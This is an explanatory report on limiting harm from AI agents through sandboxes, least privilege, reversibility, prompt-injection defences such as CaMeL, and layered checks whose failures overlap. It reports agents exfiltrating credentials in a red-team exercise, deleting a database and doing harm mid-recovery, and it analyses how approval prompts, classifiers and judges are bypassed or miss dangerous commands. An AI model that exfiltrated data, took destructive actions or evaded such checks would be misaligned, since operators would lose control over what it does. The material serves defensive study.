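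More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on later fakes, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely both to finish a lesson and to spot a fake. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

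The employer also could not solve the problem by identifying a careless minority. About 10 per cent of staff clicked on a phishing email in the first month, and 56 per cent had done so at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the last.

The trial covered only one organisation, and it counted clicks rather than stolen passwords. The untrained group may have learned something from the error message. Ho and colleagues also did not study whether training makes people report suspicious emails sooner, which could protect co-workers who have not opened theirs yet. But an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another company found no benefit from this kind of training, so the small effect in San Diego is unlikely to be specific to that organisation.

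Better filters can't remove the need for other protection either. The health system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at the gateway. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), a success rate of 99.9 per cent could still let through about 15,000 potentially malicious ones. Ho and colleagues think technical measures would probably be a better use of money than training. Two such measures are designed to protect accounts even after someone clicks a phishing link. A password manager fills in a password only on the genuine site, and a physical security key prevents anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

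### How violations become normal

Unlike phishing, which deceives people who are trying to follow the rules, other failures develop slowly among people who know the rules well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

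Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The joint had two rubber seals, and its designers had expected that gas would never damage either one. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found damage to a seal. They concluded that the seal had enough safety margin and that the other would hold if the damaged one failed, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they repeated this reasoning, each time starting from the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

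The night before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan concludes that the managers largely followed the rules, which is more troubling than the common view that they broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. They held the required reviews and recorded the risk, but they were applying a looser standard than before.

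Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, but it was weak evidence. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if every launch had a one in ten chance of being fatal, the first 24 would all have been safe about 8 per cent of the time (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). AISI's reasoning was similar when it kept giving agents open internet access because earlier and weaker models had caused no trouble.

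René Amalberti, a French safety specialist, built on a model that Rasmussen published in 1997. In that model, managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures push work towards the edge of what is safe. In a 2006 article on health care, Amalberti, Charles Vincent and colleagues argued that most real work settles between what the written rules allow and what is dangerous, in a zone that is officially forbidden but generally tolerated.

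In a hypothetical office, two people must check every payment above £5,000. At the end of a busy month, the second person signs without looking. The supplier is paid on time, which pleases the manager, and nothing goes wrong. Within a year, signing without checking is routine, and new recruits learn to do the same. Koppel and colleagues found this behavior on hospital wards, where the second nurse assigned to check a high-risk medicine sometimes confirmed it without reviewing it.

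The two accounts call for different remedies. If people have gradually changed the standard itself, as at NASA, someone needs to compare current practice with the original reason for the limit. If everyone still knows the rule but has stopped following it, as in the office, the manager should ask why payments pile up at the end of the month, or whether checking every payment above £5,000 is worth the trouble.

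### Workarounds that protect patients

Some departures from rules aren't drift, because hospitals have plenty of cases that their rules don't fit. A patient may need a drug immediately while the scanner is broken, or a wristband may be under sterile drapes during a procedure. Koppel and colleagues accept that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. On Piper Alpha, too, some people survived because they ignored the emergency procedure.

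This argument rests on examples, since Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm and could not tell which workarounds hurt patients. The person who takes a shortcut is also a poor judge of it. A nurse who lets a patient sleep sees the benefit at once, but she may never learn that she gave someone the wrong dose. Some workarounds are surely useful, but that does not show that most are, or that staff can tell which ones are.

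Even a useful workaround can hide the fault that made it necessary. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed nurses in nine American hospitals and reported in 2003 that those who met an obstacle usually found a way around it and seldom told anyone who could remove it. Patients got what they needed, but the next nurse met the same obstacle.

Blocking every workaround would be dangerous, then, but so would allowing them all. Many hospitals' record systems offer a compromise. In an emergency, a doctor can open the file of a patient she would not normally have access to, but she has to give a reason, and the hospital can review the decision afterwards. This override keeps a badly fitting rule from harming the patient and leaves a record of where the rule doesn't fit. It can also become a habit, as the barcode overrides did, so the hospital has to watch how often staff use it and fix whatever drives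 them to it.

The case for providing a way to override a safeguard is strongest where waiting could kill someone. An AI agent tidying customer records seldom faces such an emergency. Deleting a file can usually wait until a member of staff has looked at it, so an operator can safely block far more of an agent's actions than a hospital can of a nurse's.

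## How can the harm an AI agent could do be limited in advance?

An operator can start with the worst thing an AI agent could do with its present access, whether through its own error, a careless user or an outsider's trick, and then cut that access until the worst outcome is bearable. Road designers use a similar method under Vision Zero, working backwards from the force a body can survive to the speed a street should allow.

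Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains why such limits matter more as agents improve. The risk of using an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage that failure could do. According to the company, better training and safeguards have made failures steadily less likely, but the potential damage keeps growing because people give more capable agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services, but by May 2026 such access was routine.

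### What takes the place of speed

The damage an AI agent can do depends on what it has permission to do, which systems it can reach, how many actions it can take before somebody notices, and whether anyone can undo them.

Suppose a company has 50,000 customer records and an agent that can delete them one at a time. A rate limit holds the agent to 20 deletions an hour, and a clerk checks the log at the end of each eight-hour day. The agent can delete at most 20 × 8 = 160 records before she notices. Checking twice a day would halve that number. If the system keeps deleted records for 48 hours, she can restore them all.

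A limit on actions per hour limits how many records an agent can delete only if each action can delete just one. PocketOS lost its whole database in nine seconds, and such a limit would have done little against a command that destructive. An operator therefore has to limit what each action can do before limiting the number of actions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) takes an early step toward a scale for reversibility by sorting 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions for editing files or sending messages, into five classes.

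| Class | Can the effect be reversed? | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to reverse | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly, from a saved earlier state | 5.8% |
| Compensable | Nearly, by a further action at a known cost | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | No | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57 per cent) are labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts, and one of the researchers, reviewing a sample with an AI model's help, agreed with only 75 of 148. He rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to reverse than labelled, so the table may understate how hard changes are to reverse. The table also counts tools, not how often agents use them, and an agent may read a hundred files for each one it deletes.

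Operators can make some actions safer by making them reversible. For example, if the system saves a copy of a file before an agent overwrites it, operators can restore the original.

### Limits that hold when somebody breaks a rule

Most techniques for limiting an agent's access are older than AI agents. One is the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, so that a command to delete everything deletes only what is inside. A sandbox can be a container, which isolates programs but usually shares the core of the computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer.

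The operator has to put everything the job needs into the sandbox, which can be difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of weaknesses that would let them do so. In some cases, a sandbox had blocked legitimate work such as software tests. Many products then offer to run the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off.

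Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, for example through an account that can't delete records. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) contrasts this kind of control with "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the operator writes a rule into the prompt and hopes the model follows it. A security standard from the non-profit OWASP, cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), requires ordinary software, rather than the model, to make access decisions.

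Permissions suit exact rules, such as "this account may not delete", but no permission setting will stop an agent from flattering customers. For vague rules, such as one against flattery, an imperfect control on the model's behaviour is the best available, as Baracaldo accepts.

Fixed rules can also keep working after a user tires of prompts and turns them off. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that forbids a tool applies even in Claude Code's bypass mode. An employer who expects some developers to choose that mode can still block the most dangerous tools. Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated containers and virtual machines.

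Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that prove who is making a request. If the operator stores them outside the agent's environment, the agent can't reveal them or use them for another purpose. If the agent still needs to reach a service, the operator can issue a temporary key with fewer rights and cancel it without changing the user's own password.

An operator can restrict where an agent sends data, usually by listing approved destinations and blocking all other outgoing connections. This can stop a leak even after the agent has read something confidential. But it also prevents the agent from looking up unfamiliar documentation or downloading a new tool, which is why the AI Security Institute had left the internet open to its agents in July 2026.

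In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats. The model's own protections had little to detect, because the request came from the user the model was meant to serve. According to Anthropic, only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case, which means blocking the transfer or keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them.

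Spending and rate limits are much less studied. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes budgets for money, time, energy and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) among the things an operator should specify, but gives no evidence on how large they should be. A token budget mainly controls cost, and an agent can delete a database using very few tokens. To limit harm, an operator would do better to cap the number of payments, messages to customers or changed records.

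The last two limits in the table, staged changes and backups, let an agent act but make the results reversible. A staged change waits in a holding area until someone accepts it.

| Limit | A failure it can still contain | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | User approves a destructive command | Someone connects valuable data or runs the agent outside | Some legitimate work won't run |
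| Least privilege | Agent ignores an instruction | Operator grants broad access to save time | Somebody has to work out each task's needs |
| Credentials kept outside | User or outsider gives a harmful instruction | Someone leaves a key in a readable file | Extra software between agent and service |
| Control of outgoing connections | Agent tries to send out confidential data | Data leaves through an approved destination | Agent can't use the rest of the internet |
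| Spending and rate limits | Agent repeats an error unobserved | One action does all the damage | Large jobs slow down or stop halfway |
| Staged changes | Agent damages files without realising | User accepts the changes without looking | Reviewing, and waiting for results |
| Backups and undo | User, operator and agent all let a deletion through | Backups are old or within the agent's reach | Storage, and care when restoring |

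The limits work best against careless users and unreliable agents, but most do little against a careless operator, because the operator sets them. One remedy is to have someone else control them. Railway's disaster backups saved PocketOS's data because they didn't depend on anything PocketOS had set up. Similarly, a company's administrators can decide which folders their staff may let Anthropic's desktop agent access.

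### Three products with three boundaries

Anthropic's May 2026 account describes how the company applied these limits in three products and what went wrong. When Claude runs code for a user on the claude.ai website, it works in a container on Anthropic's servers that has no access to the user's files and disappears after the session. An error there can do very little damage, but the agent also can't do much useful work on the user's documents.

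Claude Code, in contrast, runs on a developer's machine because it has to work with the developer's files. At first it relied on approval prompts, but within weeks users were tiring of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and make changes inside the project folder, but has no network access unless the user allows it. Most steps could then do little harm outside the project, so the agent didn't need to ask about them, and approval prompts fell by 84 per cent.

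The fall in prompts shows that the agent interrupts people less often, but it doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. A developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would now see 16 and might read them more carefully, though Anthropic doesn't report whether users did. The sandbox leaves the project folder exposed, so a developer still needs a copy of her work elsewhere.

Claude Cowork does office work on a user's desktop. Its users often can't tell whether a command is safe, so asking them to approve one would provide little protection. Anthropic concluded that these users need a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on their judgement. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The chosen folder can be read-only, or it can allow changes but not deletions. Passwords stay outside the virtual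 machine.

The stricter boundary had practical drawbacks. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was useless and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the part that handles planning and conversation outside the virtual machine but still ran code inside it. According to the company, this weakened security very little, because the virtual machine still controls which files and connections the code can reach.

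Mature components held up in all three Anthropic products, while parts that the company had written itself failed. The virtual machines and containers had been through years of attacks on other systems before anyone used them for AI. In one of the failures, files could leave through a connection the product needed, because Anthropic had checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. It now checks both. Anthropic had also received reports of weaknesses in Claude Code where a protection took effect too late. Three products from one company are a small sample, and mature software has flaws too, but a firm with fewer security engineers than Anthropic has even more reason not to build its own barrier.

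Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect records afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. That is a serious loss, since live monitoring of network traffic led AISI to stop its runaway agents. A company that isolates an agent should therefore keep monitoring the connections that cross the boundary.

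### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Sandboxes limit the damage from prompt injection without preventing it. In the NCSC's guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains why prevention is so hard. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, outsiders slip commands into a form meant for data. Programmers can stop it completely by telling the database which parts are data. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text before it, without separating commands from data.

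The guidance passes on a simple rule: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has just read a supplier's invoice could not then pay it, because suppliers aren't allowed to make payments from the company's account. This is safe, but it prevents agents from doing much of what people want them to do.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of that usefulness. It builds on an idea from Simon Willison, who had suggested dividing the work between a model with privileges and a model without them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to a colleague, Anna:

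1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to Anna.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the summary, it passes the notes to a second model, which can read them but has no tools.
3. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the operator's rules, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't entitled to it.

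If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to send them to a stranger, it may fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that sends the notes to a stranger. The hidden text can still spoil the summary Anna receives, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than it protects the content.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where several agents work together. On 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. On a separate set of tasks with planted instructions, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The attacks that still succeeded all did so at hand-overs between agents. When the researchers also kept instructions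 and outside data apart at those points, no attack succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 points.

Without CaMeL, the planted instructions rarely worked on the leading models included in these averages, succeeding in 1.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. An operator using either model would give up roughly 13 tasks in every 100 to stop attacks that seldom worked. But these were standard attacks from a benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones, adapted to the target, have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL is most useful where an attacker has a strong motive and a successful attack would be disastrous.

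Estimates of how many tasks an agent can still complete under CaMeL vary widely. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking and travel systems, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. In the tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. According to *MetaPermit* (2026), much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that did not complete the user's task. Both papers promote rival designs. Differences in how CaMeL was set up may also explain part of the gap. Its planner has to write its program before it sees any results, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needed a full description of what each tool would return.

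Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a program that was already open. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt at the same tasks, it kept 28 per cent. A misleading screen could still send the agent down a wrong branch of its plan.

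Fixed plans suit software engineering poorly, because an engineer looks at each result before choosing the next step. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two agents. One reads everything but can't act, and it sends short hints to the other, which acts but doesn't read the untrusted text. Designers can shorten the hints for more security or lengthen them for more usefulness, so the cap on hint length is similar to a speed limit. The cap relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models need long texts. If attackers learned to use shorter ones, designers would have to lower it.

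### Undoing what an agent has done

When a harmful action gets past every other limit, the operator has to repair the damage. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Among those with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved a partly or wholly permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. People are more likely to post about serious losses than about ones they quickly reversed, so the permanent share is probably lower in everyday use.

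Few designs include a way to undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Undoing effects on outside systems was even rarer.

Letting an agent repair its own half-finished work is risky. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines what happens when an agent's code fails halfway through. For example, an agent might put an item in a shopping basket, then hit an error while placing the order. If it rewrites the code and runs everything again, the customer may get two of the item. The researchers examined 143 half-finished jobs in simulated shopping and other applications. In 30 of them, the agent did harm as it continued, and none of that harm had been repaired by the end of the run. Weighting the sample to match the full set of recorded runs gives a harm rate of 24.6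 per cent, with a range of 16 to 34 per cent.

Twenty of the 30 cases were duplications. In the other ten, the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, so a check for repeated actions would have missed them. Most of the runs came from older or small models, and nearly all the confirmed cases concerned the shopping application, so the rate may not hold for current agents elsewhere. Even so, a spending or rate limit that cuts an agent off mid-job could leave the same kind of half-finished work, so it would be safer to let the agent complete or cancel the current step first.

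One alternative is to hold back all changes until the job is done. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, but the original files don't change until the user accepts the result, which the agent cannot do itself. After every command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

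The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, one command meant to format code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the job, but the original files were still intact and the user could reject the changes.

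Nobody tested whether real users would reject harmful changes at the final review. The review is a kind of approval prompt, and a user who trusts the agent may accept everything. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage was easy to spot. YoloFS had little effect on the agent's success rate on 112 routine tasks, which was 99 per cent with YoloFS and 98 per cent without. The agent also needed the user less often, 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

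Simpler versions keep a history of earlier states instead of a holding area. OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), saves a hidden copy of the project's files at each step that changes them, so one command can restore them. Copying a whole machine uses more storage. According to *Returning to Development States* (2026), simpler methods are often enough when the work is mostly in files, but full copies become more useful when the work involves databases or installed software.

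Restoring an old copy of a file can itself do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful method, which compared the versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the decision to a person. A test that checks only whether the file matches its state before the agent's edit would pass even if the colleague's work had been erased.

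Knowing which actions are reversible doesn't by itself spare users from prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 harmless recorded runs and found that a system using them would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every change. Most of the changes in those runs were hard to reverse, or at least nobody had prepared to reverse them. Prompts become unnecessary when an operator builds a way to undo an action, as YoloFS does for files.

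### Where the comparison with roads fails

Leaks made up 17 per cent of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't take back a patient's diagnosis once it has leaked, so the operator's only chance to prevent that harm is before the data leaves. YoloFS therefore lets the agent change files freely in the holding area but can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive one.

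Size is also a poor guide to the harm from a leak. Cutting a leak by 40 per cent may remove none of the damage, because one short password can open a whole system, while a thousand pages of public documents may be worthless to an attacker.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents save the state of a system before every destructive action. It acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails or other outside effects, and recommends that a person approve irreversible actions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises explicit approval before an agent sends external emails or makes irreversible changes. The actions that matter most would then depend on approval prompts, which users accept almost automatically. These prompts may work better if they become rare, so an operator who makes ordinary actions reversible could also make the remaining prompts more effective, though no published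 experiment has tested this.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows how much harm from an agent is tolerable. Crash researchers can estimate how likely a pedestrian is to die at a given speed in any town, because human bodies are similar enough. Organisations differ far more. Losing 160 customer addresses may be a nuisance for a shop, while losing one allergy record could kill a hospital patient.

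Waghmare and Sufi (2026) describe *POLAR*, a system that blocks actions whose reversibility score falls below a set level, so a threshold is technically possible. But the score measures whether a system can return to its earlier state, not how much people suffer in the meantime. PocketOS, for example, recovered its data, but too late for some of the people collecting cars.

An operator can set a limit by deciding how much loss the organisation could absorb, such as one day's work or £500 in mistaken payments, and restricting the agent so that it can't cause more. The limit is a judgement, and a regulator or customer might choose a lower one. David C concludes that a task where no loss is acceptable may not be a good use for a language model.

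## When do several safeguards fail together?

For irreversible actions, an operator needs checks that stop mistakes beforehand. Every check misses something, so operators usually combine several. The protection they gain depends on how many checks they use and whether those checks miss the same things.

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, harm gets through only where the holes in every layer line up. If the layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions would together miss 1 per cent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends this calculation to ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail on the same cases, because nine of the layers then add no protection.

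Supporting the figure of one in ten billion with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raised this problem for software that people's lives depend on. They argued that, at very low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

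Safeguards may not fail independently. Reason describes how managers create the conditions for errors, and one decision, such as cutting staff, can weaken several safeguards at once. Safeguards can also fail together because they share a location. PocketOS lost its database and its nearby backups because one command could reach both.

### What bypassing does to the sum

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that every layer is working, which is a poor assumption when a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with approval prompts off. Suppose a working layer has a miss rate of m, and people bypass it in a share b of cases. It misses everything while they bypass it and a share m the rest of the time, so its real miss rate is:

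b + (1 − b)m

With m at 10 per cent and b at 25 per cent, the layer's overall miss rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 32.5 per cent. Most of these misses happen while the layer is off. The table uses the same figures for two layers that fail independently when working.

| How people bypass the two layers | Calculation | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 × 0.10 | 1% |
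| Each layer separately, a quarter of the time | 0.325 × 0.325 | 10.6% |
| Both at once with a single setting, a quarter of the time | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 | 25.8% |

When layers share an off switch, making each layer more accurate helps very little. Halving both miss rates to 5 per cent would lower the share of harmful actions that get through only from 25.8 to 25.2 per cent, while halving the bypass rate would lower it to 13.4 per cent. Adding a third layer that the switch doesn't control could help even more. If that layer also missed 10 per cent of harmful actions, independently of the others, only 2.6 per cent would get through.

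The formula assumes that harmful actions are equally common whether or not people have bypassed the layer. It may therefore overestimate the risk for developers who turn off prompts only when they work on a disposable copy, and underestimate it for those who turn them off to meet a deadline, when they are also more likely to give an agent careless instructions.

### A person and a classifier judge the same commands

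Anthropic compared manual approval in Claude Code with the auto-mode classifier in an experiment that also reveals how far their failures overlap.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The same commands also went to the classifier.

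The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
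| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught 13.6 per cent of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16, but they caught six. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments, provided the 1,053 cases were unrelated. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one that looked innocent to both the testers and the classifier could explain much of the gap.

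If every command that either check objected to had been stopped, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (10.4 per cent) would still have got through, compared with 11.0 per cent for the classifier alone. Even if the two checks had missed commands independently, 9.5 per cent would have got through. The overlap therefore matters less here than the testers' poor performance, because a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven can't add much to any other check.

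Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely than careful readers to reach their fiftieth prompt.

These testers were not working on their own code, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. A developer protecting her own project might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and these testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. Using clearly dangerous commands probably also favoured the classifier, since a person has a better chance of catching a command that is harmless in most projects but disastrous in hers.

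The 89 per cent catch rate for dangerous commands would be more informative if Anthropic had also reported how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, since a filter could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands. At Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions have included a block, but nobody has said how many of those blocks were mistaken. Willison instead drew attention to the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through.

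Anthropic compared the two checks side by side, not in sequence. In a working product, the first check changes what the second has to do. If the classifier handles routine commands, the person sees fewer prompts and may stay as alert as the testers were at the start. She may also assume that anything reaching her has already passed a competent check. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of the machine.

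### Why separate work fails in the same places

By 1986, engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps, and Swedish railways used a pair for signals around Gothenburg. That year, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions fail independently, as the method assumed.

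Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an imaginary missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not to discuss their work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

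Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation.

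Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had warned that the result came from one fairly small program and might not apply to others. They also accepted that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

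Programs written by people who never spoke can fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose nine in ten harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each of two layers misses 2 per cent of them. The remaining tenth are hard, and each layer misses 82 per cent of those. Overall, each layer misses 10 per cent (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). Even if neither layer influences the other in any way, together they miss:

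0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

That is nearly seven times the 1 per cent you get by multiplying the averages. Statisticians call the difference a covariance, which measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from one case to the next. Ghanem uses it to explain why AI checks may share more blind spots than people do. A model that writes code and a model that reviews it have often learned from the same public code, so if one treats a flaw as normal, the other probably will too. Buying the reviewer from a different company doesn't remove that common source. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis about AI systems that build, defend and test software, because nobody has measured all three together.

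Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs, using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 trial cases. At least two of those 48 failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

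The agents' most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Imperfect programs often failed on exactly the same cases even when they were written in different programming languages, as 81 of 146 such pairs did.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

An operator choosing checks for an agent needs to know which ones differ enough to be worth combining. In October 2026, Yang (*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*) tested this with five checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which the checks should have blocked 560. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them from the same company.

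| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Missed together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges (Yang) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Tester and classifier (Anthropic) | 86.4% and 11.0% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

Adding a second judge to the first halved the misses, while adding the fixed rules cut them by almost 90%, even though the rules were less accurate on their own.

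Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges in the table, this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Under Yang's stricter way of counting misses, pairs of judges came to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge combined with the rules came to 1.9 to 2.1. Using a judge from another company helped little, since pairs that included one still came to less than 1.5 layers.

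How accurate a check is on its own turned out to be a poor guide to how much it adds to the other checks. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule set, its own misses fell by a fifth. But the larger rule set stopped no action that the original rules and any three of the judges would have let through.

The count also depends on what happens when a judge passes a decision to a person. One judge asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if the reviewer stops all 47, 9.8 per cent if the reviewer stops none, and about 8.7 per cent if the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. An operator who counts every referred action as caught is relying on the reviewer to stop it.

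The fixed rules may look better than they are for several reasons. Yang developed both the rules and the collections of test actions, and the project had added rules after some of those actions exposed gaps. The rules missed 53 per cent of 87 harmful actions in areas the original rules did not cover, such as cloud services. Every check missed most cases in a set of risky code from another team, and the overlap in misses for pairs that included the rules was roughly midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Yang's formal test also did not establish that the rules' misses were independent of the judges'. It showed no clear link between them, but there was too little data to rule one out.

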